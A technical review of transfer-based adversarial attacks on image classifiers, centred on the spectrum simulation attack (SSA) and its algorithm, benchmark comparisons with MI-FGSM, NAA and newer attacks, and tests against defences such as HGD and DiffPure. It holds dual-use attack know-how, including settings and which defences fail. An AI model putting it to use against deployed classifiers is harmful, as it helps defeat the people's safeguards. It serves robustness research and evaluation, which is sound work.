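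Jiang and Chen (2026) report supporting evidence in *The Scissors Effect*. They calculated what share of a network's gradient spectrum, on a logarithmic scale, lay in the upper half of the frequency range. The share was 0.55 for ResNet-50, 0.39 for Inception-v3 and 0.37 for the transformer ViT-B/16, but 0.55 for Swin-B, another transformer. Three adversarially trained networks had shares of only 0.17 to 0.35, so training method separated the networks more clearly than architecture did. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained in the same way, which they attribute to the models relying on similar frequencies.

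### The algorithm

If the attacker knew the target's spectrum saliency map, they could try to alter the image so that the surrogate's map resembled it. A transfer attacker doesn't have that map, so SSA alters the spectrum at random and averages the results. The transformation is

T(x) = IDCT( DCT(x + ξ) ⊙ M )

where ξ is random noise, M is a random mask with one number per coefficient, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In each iteration, the attacker does the following N times, with new noise and a new mask each time:

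1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of the current image xₜ.
2. Apply the DCT to each colour channel.
3. Multiply each coefficient by its own random number, drawn uniformly between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ.
4. Apply the inverse transform to get an ordinary image.
5. Feed this image to the surrogate and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to xₜ.

The attacker then averages the N gradients and updates the image:

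xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign( (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇ₓJ(Tᵢ(xₜ), y) ) )

This is the basic version. The momentum version feeds the averaged gradient into MI-FGSM's running total.

Long and colleagues used σ = 16, ρ = 0.5 and N = 20, along with the standard budget and ten iterations. An attack therefore takes 20 × 10 = 200 gradient calculations per image, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM and 40 for NAA. The budget applies only to the adversarial image, so the temporary copies can differ from the photograph by far more than 16 per pixel. For example, a multiplier of 0.5 on the lowest frequency alone halves a channel's average brightness.

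A two-pixel image shows what the mask does. Suppose the pixel values are (10, 6) and there is no noise. The two coefficients are

c₀ = (10 + 6)/√2 ≈ 11.31
c₁ = (10 − 6)/√2 ≈ 2.83

Multiplying them by the mask (1.2, 0.6) gives about 13.58 and 1.70. The inverse transform takes their sum and difference and divides each by √2, which gives pixel values of (10.8, 8.4). The average brightness has risen by 20%, from 8 to 9.6, and the difference between the pixels has shrunk by 40%, from 4 to 2.4.

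The mask also changes the gradient during backpropagation. Suppose the surrogate's gradient at the altered image (10.8, 8.4) is (1, −4). To get the gradient with respect to the original pixels, the chain rule multiplies the gradient's frequency coefficients by the same mask. The resulting pixel gradient is (−0.3, −3.3), so this copy pushes the first pixel down instead of up. Each copy therefore contributes a gradient that is computed at a different image and has its frequencies weighted differently. Code that differentiates with respect to the altered copy instead of the original image omits this reweighting.

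### Results on ordinary networks

Long and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-style images from the NIPS 2017 competition. The table gives success rates for adversarial examples made on Inception-v3, the surrogate. The averages cover the other five networks tested, including ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | Average of five |
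|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 50.6% | 47.2% | 40.6% | 45.4% |
| SSA without momentum | 200 | 65.0% | 58.9% | 50.3% | 56.7% |
| Variance tuning with momentum | 210 | 75.0% | 69.6% | 62.7% | 67.5% |
| SIM with NI-FGSM | 50 | 76.0% | 75.8% | 67.7% | 72.4% |
| FIA with momentum | 40 | 83.6% | 80.0% | 72.7% | 78.3% |
| SSA with momentum | 200 | 88.2% | 85.8% | 81.0% | 83.9% |

SSA with momentum had the highest success rate on every network except the surrogate, which it still fooled 99.6% of the time. It beat variance tuning by 16 percentage points. This comparison is the most informative because the two attacks need almost the same number of gradients and both average over noisy copies. FIA came within six percentage points of SSA with a fifth of the gradient calculations.

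The paper reports an average success rate of 88.8% for SSA with momentum across all four surrogates, including attacks on the surrogates themselves. Without those attacks, the average is 86.7%. Attacks from ResNet-152 on two smaller ResNets, which succeeded about 97.5% of the time, still raise that average.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) criticizes SSA for taking considerable time. In the original tests on an RTX 3090 graphics card, the basic version took 1.9 to 3.8 seconds per image, depending on the surrogate. The transforms accounted for about 0.6 seconds of this. That is slow for testing millions of images, but it would hardly deter an attacker who needs only a few.

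### Combinations and defended models

Long and colleagues compared SSA with its competitors on defended models only in combination with other techniques, because the plain versions of these attacks do less well there. They started with TI-DIM, which combines TIM and DIM with momentum. The table gives average success rates over nine defences, including three adversarially trained networks, JPEG compression and a network that cleans the image before classification.

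| Surrogate | TI-DIM | Admix + TI-DIM | SSA + TI-DIM | SSA + SIM + TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 39.0% | 66.1% | 74.7% | 79.3% |
| Inception-v4 | 36.2% | 69.4% | 73.8% | 82.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 44.2% | 79.0% | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 51.4% | 77.7% | 82.2% | 86.7% |
| All four together | 72.6% | 89.8% | 92.2% | 95.4% |

Adding SSA to TI-DIM raised the average success rate by 31 to 38 points with a single surrogate. Admix includes SIM by default, so the fairer comparison is with the last column, where SSA is ahead throughout. The 95.4% success rate in the abstract comes from attacking four surrogates at once with SSA, momentum and three other transformations, so it doesn't measure SSA alone.

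These surrogates all had ordinary training. Jiang and Chen found that combining SSA with random resizing and padding can weaken the attack when the surrogate is adversarially trained. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding this step to SSA raised the success rate against Swin-B from 73.8% to 81.6%. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it lowered the rate from 54.1% to 47.5%. In another implementation, where SSA alone did no better than MI-FGSM, the step lowered the rate by 15.6 points. An evaluator who adds every available transformation may therefore get a weaker attack than SSA alone.

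### What the noise, the mask and the number of copies contribute

Long and colleagues also ran SSA with only the noise and with only the mask. Each improved transfer, and using both worked best. The researchers then varied each setting of the basic version, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

Success on ordinary networks rose as the noise increased to σ = 16 and tended to fall beyond that. For the mask, success peaked at ρ = 0.5, where the multipliers range from 0.5 to 1.5. The researchers suggest that wider ranges alter the image too much. Success was lowest with one copy (N = 1), rose quickly as copies were added, and grew only slowly after N = 20.

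"Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack" also tests splitting the image into blocks before applying the DCT, as JPEG compression does with blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. Larger blocks gave higher success rates, and treating the whole image as one block gave the highest.

Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, independently confirmed the importance of the number of copies. They varied it from 1 to 20 for four attacks, with VGG-16 as the surrogate. More copies helped SSA, SIM and Admix considerably but made little difference to DIM. They attribute this to the random variation that strong transformations add to the gradient, which the attacker has to average away. They also warn that comparing an attack that uses many copies with one that uses few can be unfair, since part of the difference comes from the averaging.

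### Does SSA imitate other networks?

Each altered copy does correspond to a different network in the literal sense, namely one that applies the noise and mask before classifying. The stronger claim in the paper is that these networks come closer to the target. Its theoretical argument doesn't establish that. Long and colleagues show that after the transformation the spectrum saliency map becomes

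S′ = (S + K) ⊙ M

where K depends on how the gradient changes between the original and altered images. So the map changes, but nearly any alteration of the input would change it. Nothing in the formula makes it more like another network's map.

In a visual comparison of the maps, the average map from five SSA copies covered almost all the frequencies that were prominent for the other networks, while the maps from SIM and Admix covered fewer. Coverage alone doesn't show that the maps are similar, because a map that is bright everywhere would also cover all the others.

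The best evidence that frequencies matter is an experiment in which Long and colleagues removed the DCT and applied the same noise and mask directly to the pixels. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the frequency version's average success rate was 15 percentage points higher, and it also did better with the other three surrogates. The comparison is reasonably fair because the DCT preserves lengths, so a mask with ρ = 0.5 typically changes the image by about 29% of its L2 norm in both versions.

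A mask on the pixels spreads the change across the image as heavy grain, with a standard deviation of about 37 at a mid-grey value of 128, while a mask on the coefficients puts most of the change into the few large ones, so it mainly shifts brightness and colour. The paper's examples show altered colours and intact objects. The frequency version may therefore work better simply because the surrogate can still recognise the picture, which makes its gradients more useful. A direct test would measure whether gradients from SSA's copies align better with the gradients of real target networks than gradients from other transformations do.

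A variant called SSA-H also casts doubt on the explanation that SSA works by covering the frequencies that many different networks rely on. Zhang, Yao and Wang altered only the highest 20% of the frequency range, and the average success rate rose by 1.84 points. The gain is small, but if that explanation were right, restricting SSA to a fifth of the frequencies should have lowered the success rate.

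Jiang and Chen propose instead that input transformations help because averaging over altered copies removes noise from the surrogate's gradient. They tested this with random resizing. Averaging 20 gradients from resized copies reduced the random variation to about 6% of that in a single ordinary gradient for an ordinary ResNet-50, but raised it to 138% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose gradients contain little noise. Resizing raised MI-FGSM's average transfer success from 44.0% to 58.6% with the ordinary surrogate and lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with the adversarially trained one. If transformed copies helped mainly by standing in for other networks, one would expect resizing to help in both cases.

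Jiang and Chen call this mechanism only a candidate. One adversarially trained surrogate had noisy gradients like those of an ordinary network, yet resizing still reduced its success. They also didn't repeat the noise measurement for SSA, but they did measure how well two independently drawn gradients agree under each method, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the value was 0.97 with no transformation, 0.58 with Admix, and between 0.13 and 0.42 with SSA, depending on mask strength.

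This supports Long and colleagues' claim that SSA's copies are more varied than Admix's. But two later spatial attacks had values of 0.27 and 0.28, in the middle of SSA's range. The structure invariant attack (SIA) splits the image into blocks and transforms each differently, while block shuffle and rotation (BSR) rearranges and rotates the blocks. Spatial changes can therefore also produce varied gradients, and both attacks scored above SSA on average in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark.

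Spatial and frequency transformations overlap. Halving every pixel value halves every DCT coefficient, so SIM is equivalent to SSA with a constant mask and no noise. Halving turns the two-pixel image (10, 6) into (5, 3), which has the same relative contrast, whereas SSA can change brightness and contrast separately. TIM's blur weakens the high frequencies of the gradient, and interpolation during resizing smooths away fine detail. Shifting an image without resizing it leaves its frequency content largely intact. SSA differs from these methods mainly in drawing a separate random multiplier for every frequency.

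### Frequency-based attacks since SSA

Later attacks also alter frequencies but differ in which ones they change. Zhang, Yao and Wang extended SSA-H into SSA+, which applies scaling, noise and dropout (setting random coefficients to zero) within the high-frequency range. SSA+ improved on SSA by 5.36 points. Mixed-frequency inputs, which *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* groups with SSA, add high-frequency detail from other images before the gradient calculation. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion* (2025) uses the Fourier transform, which is closely related to the DCT, to amplify selected high frequencies, and combines gradients from several image scales.

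*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) starts like SSA, by adding Gaussian noise and applying the DCT, but emphasises the other end of the spectrum. It multiplies each coefficient X by

1 + γ · E

where E is the coefficient's normalised size and γ sets the strength. Large coefficients grow the most, and in photographs these are mainly the low and middle frequencies.

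Both choices can make sense, depending on the target. Long and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary networks are highly sensitive to high-frequency noise, while adversarially trained ones resist it better but remain vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. An attacker who doesn't know how the operator trained the target has a reason to cover the whole frequency range, as SSA does.

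The frequencies an attacker alters in the temporary copies can also differ from those that end up in the perturbation. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) controls the perturbation's frequencies indirectly, by searching for the adversarial image in an image generator's compressed representation. The generator's decoder then turns the result back into pixels. The attack's perturbations were concentrated at very low frequencies, while those from P2FA and from MI-FGSM with global momentum initialisation, which both change pixels directly, extended further into high frequencies.

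*Season* (2026) processes the gradient instead of the image. It criticises earlier methods for suppressing much of the gradient's high-frequency content, and it separates out this content and directs it at background textures instead. It adds only a small, fixed amount of computation because the underlying attack has already computed the gradient.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses frequencies in two places to attack models that process both images and text. It applies the DCT to the surrogate's internal features, across the patches into which the surrogate divides the image. It then brings the strongest high-frequency components, which represent rapid variation between patches, closer to those of a chosen target image. It also filters high frequencies, which here represent rapid variation between pixels,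 out of the pixel gradient.

*Frame the adversary* (2026) argues that leading frequency-based attacks are strongly biased towards particular frequencies because they lack a theoretical justification. It derives its perturbation from an optimisation problem, using transforms with more wave patterns than there are pixels. These patterns can describe both a frequency and a place in the image. Each DCT wave, by contrast, extends across the whole image, so SSA's mask can't change the texture of one object without changing the same frequencies everywhere else.

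## White-box and black-box success rates compared

The original papers can't be used to rank MI-FGSM, NAA and SSA fairly, because each used different images, surrogates and targets. Even for the same attack, results varied between papers. MI-FGSM examples made on Inception-v3 succeeded against Inception-v4 between 41% and 51% of the time, depending on the paper. Wang and colleagues ran all three attacks under the same conditions in their 2026 benchmark. SSA succeeded far more often than the other two, and NAA succeeded much less often than in its own paper.

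### One protocol for all three attacks

Wang and colleagues used the 1,000 ImageNet-style images from the NIPS 2017 competition, resized from 299 by 299 pixels to 224 by 224. They made the adversarial examples on ResNet-50 with a maximum perturbation of 16/255, ten iterations and a step size of 1.6/255. MI-FGSM was the default update rule, so its scores are the baseline for both SSA and NAA.

The seven undefended targets were three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The table gives success rates, with FGSM and I-FGSM for comparison.

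| Tested model | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | NAA | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 84.7% | 98.0% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% | 61.6% | 88.8% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% | 53.4% | 58.6% | 86.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% | 38.2% | 83.1% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 50.7% |
| PiT | 14.1% | 11.7% | 22.5% | 29.6% | 68.3% |
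| Visformer | 18.7% | 14.4% | 26.2% | 36.6% | 76.3% |
| Swin | 19.4% | 15.7% | 28.1% | about 39% | 75.7% |
| Average of the seven targets | 28.5% | 19.6% | 34.3% | about 40% | 75.6% |

NAA's figure for Swin is approximate because it is partly worked out from the attack's published average.

The averages in the last row differ from the published ones, which are 38.3% for MI-FGSM, 40.5% for NAA and 68.7% for SSA. The published averages also include the surrogate and five defences, so they mix white-box and black-box results. Including these models shrinks SSA's lead over MI-FGSM from 41 percentage points to 30. Several published averages for feature-level attacks also don't match the rates they summarise. For example, the 13 rates listed for FIA average 41.0%, not 38.6%.

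SSA's advantage grows as the targets become less like the surrogate. Its success rate is about one and a half times MI-FGSM's on VGG-16 and three and a half times MI-FGSM's on ViT. MI-FGSM succeeds 23% of the time on average across the four transformers, and SSA succeeds 68% of the time.

Some of these successes may be errors that the target would have made without an attack. I-FGSM's 7.5% on ViT gives a rough upper limit for them, since a perturbation made on another network should rarely correct a mistake. Up to about half of MI-FGSM's 14.5% on ViT could therefore be such errors, but they make up a much smaller part of SSA's 50.7%.

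With 1,000 images, a success rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so NAA's 0.8-point lead over MI-FGSM on Inception-v3 is within sampling error. The larger differences are not due to sampling. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 images, each with one image per ImageNet class, and found that success rates varied little between sets and the ranking of attacks stayed the same.

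### Success on the surrogate is a poor guide to transfer

I-FGSM fools ResNet-50 twice as often as FGSM does, but it fools each of the seven other networks less often. NAA's success rate is 15 percentage points lower than MI-FGSM's on the surrogate but higher on every target.

An attack can transfer well without losing success on the surrogate. In the benchmark, an attack called OPS, which computes gradients through many combinations of image transformations and random perturbations, fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, 99.8% of the time and the seven targets 96.5% of the time on average. MI-FGSM has nearly the same success rate on the surrogate, but its average success rate on the targets is about a third of that of OPS.

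The surrogate score is a poor guide to how well an attack will transfer, mainly because nearly every iterative attack scores close to 100%. Wang and colleagues tested 27 attacks that change how the attacker computes or uses the gradient. All except FGSM fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, at least 95.5% of the time, yet their average success rates on the seven target models ranged from 20% to 87%. A very low surrogate score can still reveal a faulty attack.

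The gap can be even larger in targeted attacks, for which the researchers allowed 300 iterations. The self-universality attack (SU), which optimises the perturbation on both the whole image and random crops of it, made the surrogate, ResNet-50, return the chosen label every time, but the seven other networks returned it only 5% of the time on average. L2T, which learns at each iteration which transformations to combine, also scored 100% on the surrogate but reached 78% on the others. That is far above the targeted transfer rates Liu and colleagues and Dong and colleagues reported, and it shows that targeted attacks can now transfer well between undefended networks.

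OPS, the best untargeted attack in the benchmark, averaged only a 24% success rate in the targeted test, so an attack's rank in untargeted tests doesn't carry over to targeted ones.

### What access to the target's gradients adds

Papers usually call the success rate on the surrogate the white-box result and compare it with the success rates on other networks. This comparison changes the network being tested as well as the attacker's access. Measuring the effect of access alone requires attacking the same network with and without its gradients.

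Another experiment in the benchmark allows this comparison for three of the targets. Wang and colleagues ran a basic ensemble attack on ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together, again with MI-FGSM as the default update. The attacker had the gradients of all four networks.

| Target | MI-FGSM with the target's gradients | MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 only | SSA from ResNet-50 only |
|---|---|---|---|
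| VGG-16 | 100.0% | 57.9% | 88.8% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 99.9% | 53.4% | 86.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 99.5% | 37.4% | 83.1% |

Without access to the target's weights, MI-FGSM's success rate on these networks drops by 42 to 62 percentage points. SSA's success rate is only 11 to 16 points below the white-box result. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects undefended convolutional networks much less than tests with MI-FGSM alone would suggest.

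The success rates on transformers are lower, but transformers are not resistant to attacks in general. Zheng and colleagues made adversarial examples on each of 12 networks from two convolutional families (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and two transformer families (ViT and Swin), then tested them on all 12. None of the networks could resist an attack that used its own gradients. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, most attacks that used ViT as the surrogate also fooled it more than 99% of the time. MI-FGSM's 14.5% success rate on ViT therefore reflects how poorly ResNet-50 works as a surrogate for ViT.

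Zheng and colleagues also asked whether architecture explains which pairs transfer well. Attacks transferred considerably within every family, but the pattern between families was less regular. ResNet was most vulnerable to examples from ConvNeXt, another convolutional network, but ConvNeXt and the transformer Swin were also highly vulnerable to each other's examples. A tester therefore can't assume that a convolutional surrogate will do badly against every transformer.

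Adversarial divergence, a proposed alternative measure, estimates how far apart two networks' distributions of adversarial perturbations are for a given image. Pairs with lower divergence had higher transfer rates, which supports the idea that networks share weaknesses. The measure is of limited use for predicting the outcome of a real attack, because estimating the target's distribution requires access to the target or at least queries. An attacker can still use it to choose surrogates that differ from each other.

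Using more surrogate models makes attacks transfer much better. The ensemble attack on the four convolutional networks fooled the four transformers 54% of the time on average, compared with 23% for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. SSA reached 68% using only ResNet-50.

### Why NAA does so much worse than in its own paper

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NAA led MI-FGSM by more than 40 points on ordinary targets in the original paper. Its lead in the benchmark is about 6 points. Part of the difference could come from the choice of networks, but Inception-v3 was a target in both studies, and Zhang and colleagues also used a ResNet as a surrogate. The closest comparison is therefore this one:

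| Study | Surrogate | MI-FGSM on Inception-v3 | NAA on Inception-v3 | NAA on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 54.1% | 85.9% | 98.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 37.4% | 38.2% | 84.7% |

Both attacks do worse in the benchmark, but MI-FGSM loses 17 points and NAA loses 48. The transformers among the benchmark's targets can't explain this, since the target compared here is the same in both studies. Both studies also used a perturbation budget of 16 and ten iterations, so those settings can't explain it either.

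Zhang and colleagues' results count against the explanation that NAA is a poor match for residual networks. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, NAA beat MI-FGSM by an average of 36 points on the three ordinary targets. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, *BlackboxBench*, also makes it less likely that NAA is unsuited to ResNet-50 in particular. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same competition images, NAA was the best of the feature-level attacks. This supports NAA only indirectly, since it could lead its category without beating MI-FGSM by much.

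Two copies of ResNet-50 can also behave differently if their weights come from different training runs. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) also ran MI-FGSM on a ResNet-50 with the competition images, a budget of 16/255 and ten iterations. Their examples fooled MobileNet-v2 82.7% of the time, compared with 53.4% in the benchmark, and Inception-v3 53.0% of the time, up from 37.4%. They kept the images at 299 by 299 pixels and used a slightly larger step of 2/255. It is unclear whether these differences or the network weights caused the gap, but details that papers treat as minor can evidently shift a success rate by almost 30 points.

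However, a weak surrogate should hurt every attack that depends on it, and other feature-level attacks did well on the benchmark's ResNet-50. The averages below again cover the seven undefended targets.

| Feature-level attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | Average of the seven targets |
|---|---|---|
| FIA | 98.0% | 39.4% |
| NAA | 84.7% | about 40% |
| DANAA | 96.8% | 57.7% |
| RPA | 95.1% | 65.3% |
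| BFA | 98.4% | 80.7% |

The most informative comparison is with DANAA, which keeps NAA's approach but calculates the neuron weights along a different path. DANAA led NAA by only about 5 points on ordinary targets when Jin and colleagues introduced it, but leads by about 17 in the benchmark. Changing the surrogate could in principle affect one kind of path more than the other, but the size of the gap suggests that NAA's setup in the benchmark weakened it.

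The choice of layer is one plausible cause. Feature-level attacks are sensitive to it, and Zhang and colleagues' main experiments didn't include ResNet-50 among their four surrogates, so they provided no setting for it. NAA's low success rate on the surrogate, 84.7% in the benchmark, fits this explanation. In the original paper, NAA fooled its surrogates 93.0% to 98.2% of the time, and attacks on deeper layers worked best on the surrogate, so using too early a layer could lower the rate. An error or an unintended change in the reimplementation could also lower it.

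FIA's results show that the surrogate score can't settle the question. In the benchmark, FIA fooled ResNet-50 98.0% of the time but transferred no better than NAA, even though it too had beaten MI-FGSM by a wide margin in earlier papers. The problem may therefore affect both attacks. One could test this by running the original NAA code and the benchmark's version on the same ResNet-50 weights and comparing them layer by layer. For now, the 40% is best treated as the result of one implementation with one set of choices, rather than as a measure of the method's strength.

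The *BlackboxBench* results give another reason for caution about NAA. As Zheng and colleagues raised the perturbation budget, success rates rose at a similar pace for most transfer attacks but faster for NAA and FIA. These two attacks did very well with large budgets, but their success rates dropped more than those of the other attacks with small ones.

The researchers illustrate this with a photograph of a dam. With a budget of 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1 (about 2.5 out of 255), the LGV attack made the target model classify the dam as a groyne, a similar-looking barrier. NAA and FIA failed at that budget because the model's attention stayed on the dam. At 0.04 (about 10 out of 255), they shifted its attention to other parts of the image. Zheng and colleagues suggest that suppressing an object's features requires a larger perturbation than pushing the image into a neighbouring category. A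 comparison at a budget of 16 out of 255 therefore favours NAA, and its rank could fall in a test with smaller perturbations.

### What the extra success costs

Most of the computation in these attacks goes into gradients, so the number of gradient calculations per image is a rough measure of the total computation. The table assumes the original papers' settings and uses the benchmark's averages over the seven undefended targets.

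| Attack | Gradient calculations per image | Average of the seven targets |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 34.3% |
| DIM | 10 | 50.9% |
| NAA | 40 | about 40% |
| SIM | 50 | 48.5% |
| SSA | 200 | 75.6% |
| Variance tuning with MI-FGSM | 210 | 54.6% |

More computation doesn't always improve transfer. DIM scored higher than NAA with a quarter as many gradients. Variance tuning used slightly more gradients than SSA but scored 21 points lower, and it also fell well short of SSA in Long and colleagues' tests.

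An attacker can also use the same computation on more surrogates. The ensemble attack on four networks needs 40 gradients per image, the same number as NAA on one network. It fooled the four transformers 54% of the time, compared with about 31% for NAA in the benchmark. The attacker needs four suitable networks, which are easy to find for ImageNet but may not be for a specialised task.

The counts somewhat overstate how much computation NAA needs, because most of its 40 calculations take less work than a full pass through the network and back. To calculate the 30 sets of weights, the attacker only has to carry gradients back from the output to the chosen layer. In the ten attack steps, the attacker can ignore everything after that layer. The counts also don't directly indicate SSA's running time, because a graphics card can process the 20 independent copies in each iteration together.

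A test on 1,000 images takes 10,000 gradient computations with MI-FGSM, 40,000 with NAA and 200,000 with SSA. A developer who chooses MI-FGSM to save time may underestimate what an attacker could achieve by running a slower method on a single image.

### Where the three methods rank now

MI-FGSM is no longer competitive as a complete attack. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, 20 of the 27 gradient-based attacks had a higher published average. NAA's published average puts it near the middle of the 17 attacks with new objectives, though doubts about its implementation make this ranking uncertain. SSA ranks seventh of the 19 input-transformation attacks on the published average and eighth when only the seven undefended targets are counted.

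Several newer attacks do considerably better than SSA:

| Attack | Approach | Published average | Average of the seven targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | Combines many transformations and random perturbations | 91.2% | 96.5% |
| DRA | Retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images | 86.4% | 88.2% |
| MEF | Looks for a flat maximum by testing the worst points around the image | 77.5% | 86.7% |
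| L2T | Learns which transformations to combine | 76.4% | 85.5% |
| SSA | Alters the image's frequencies at random | 68.7% | 75.6% |

OPS has the highest success rate on all seven targets. The difference is greatest on ViT, where it scores 90.6%, compared with 68.4% for MEF and 50.7% for SSA. A test that used SSA as its strongest attack would make a network like ViT look much safer from transfer attacks than it is. The attacks also differ in the effort they require. DRA needs extra training of the surrogate before the attack, and Liang and colleagues note that OPS and L2T take significantly more computation than attacks with a single type of transformation.

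Researchers still use MI-FGSM's update rule in current attacks. Liang and colleagues built all of the attacks in their comparison on it. Their own method, the perspective-invariant attack (PIA), averages gradients over 20 copies of the image, each distorted as if photographed from a different angle. A variant, PIA-Mix, replaces about half of these copies with images from another transformation attack.

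Eight attacks appear in both their study and the benchmark with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the order by average success rate is the same in both. From weakest to strongest, it is MI-FGSM, TIM, DIM, SIA, BSR, DeCoWA, L2T and OPS. The two studies used different sets of targets, and in the newer one the averages of SIA, BSR and DeCoWA are within 1.2 points of each other, so the agreement on those three may be luck. Still, the rankings seem more stable than the success rates.

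PIA and PIA-Mix outperform only the simpler attacks in Liang and colleagues' comparison, although the researchers present them as better than the state of the art. Excluding the surrogate, PIA-Mix averaged a success rate of 83.5% on seven undefended networks, compared with 92.2% for OPS and 42.3% for MI-FGSM. Adding PIA's distortions to OPS raised its average to 93.3%, the highest in the study. The researchers didn't test SSA or NAA, but SIA and BSR, which both scored above SSA in the earlier benchmark, trailed PIA-Mix by about 10 points.

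Rankings of single attacks also don't measure what an attacker could gain by combining attacks. Zheng and colleagues tested 98 pairs of 15 attacks and found that most pairs were stronger than either attack alone. The best pair combined SIA with Dong and colleagues' averaging of logits over several surrogates, and had an average success rate of 78.5%.

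## What defences do to transfer attacks

The seven target networks in the last comparison had no defence. An operator who expects attacks can use adversarial training, which retrains the classifier so that perturbations affect it less. The operator can also process each image before classification, using a denoiser, random noise or a diffusion model to reduce the perturbation.

### Adversarial training

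During adversarial training, engineers attack the network at every training step and teach it the right labels for the attacked images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write the goal as

minimise over w the value of: Σ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y)

where w stands for the network's weights and the sum runs over the training images. The inner maximum is a white-box attack. Engineers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is I-FGSM from a random starting point. Wong and colleagues found that a single FGSM step works about as well if it also starts from a random point, and they trained an ImageNet classifier this way in 12 hours.

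Under FGSM's linear approximation, the inner maximum is roughly J(x, y) + ε · Σᵢ|gᵢ|, so minimising it shrinks the gradient as well as the ordinary loss. By Demontis and colleagues' formula, a smaller gradient in the target model weakens transfer attacks from any surrogate.

Adversarial training also changes the gradient's direction. A faint pattern that an attacker can reverse within the perturbation budget no longer helps to lower the training loss, so the network relies on it less. Ordinary surrogates still use such non-robust features, and perturbations that exploit these features have little effect on a network that largely ignores them.

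Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet images correctly. Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50s classified 60.9% correctly when trained with ε = 2/255 and 55.5% with ε = 4/255.

### Denoising, smoothing and diffusion purification

A denoiser is a second network trained to remove the perturbation from the image. If it is trained only to restore pixel values, a small leftover error can grow through the classifier's layers and still change the label. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) is instead trained to make the classifier's internal features match those of the clean image. It trains on examples of particular attacks, so it may fail to remove unfamiliar kinds of perturbation. The neural representation purifier (NRP) trains on perturbations that distort a network's features, and needs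 no labels.

In randomized smoothing, the operator adds fresh Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. This comes with a guarantee. If the classifier gives the winning label to a share p of noisy copies, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1 and p = 90%, R is 0.64. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 16/255 gives an L2 norm of about 24, so the guarantee doesn't cover attacks that use the usual budget in full. Only experiments can show whether smoothing resists them.

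Diffusion purification, or DiffPure, deliberately drowns the perturbation in noise. With pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, the operator first computes

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

where a is between 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures step by step, then removes the noise. For a = 0.8, a perturbation of 16 out of 255 shrinks to 0.11 on this scale, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.45. The diffusion model can't easily tell the perturbation from the noise and tends to remove both. A smaller a hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture.

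Noise hides fine patterns better than smooth ones. Averaging over a block of 8 by 8 pixels reduces the independent noise in this example to 0.056, but leaves a perturbation with the same sign across the block at 0.11. Attacks with smooth perturbations should therefore survive purification more often.

### Five defences under one protocol

Wang and colleagues also tested the attacks in their 2026 benchmark on five defended models, at the same budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates for the three methods, as well as for I-FGSM, a weak attack, and OPS, the strongest.

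| Defence | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | NAA | SSA | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 40.6% | about 40% | 46.0% | 60.9% |
| HGD | 5.9% | 17.9% | 25.8% | 72.9% | 98.1% |
| Randomized smoothing | 26.2% | 27.4% | 28.0% | 36.5% | 69.4% |
| NRP | 42.3% | 58.5% | 52.7% | 75.3% | 92.5% |
| DiffPure | 8.7% | 13.3% | 12.6% | 35.0% | 88.9% |

HGD seems to give little protection against SSA, which fools it 72.9% of the time, close to SSA's 75.6% average on the seven undefended networks. The comparison is inexact because the classifier behind HGD's denoiser isn't one of those seven. A developer who tested HGD only with MI-FGSM would think it a good defence.

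DiffPure resists SSA much better, with SSA fooling it 35.0% of the time. OPS still fools it 88.9% of the time, so purification doesn't stop transfer attacks in general at this budget.

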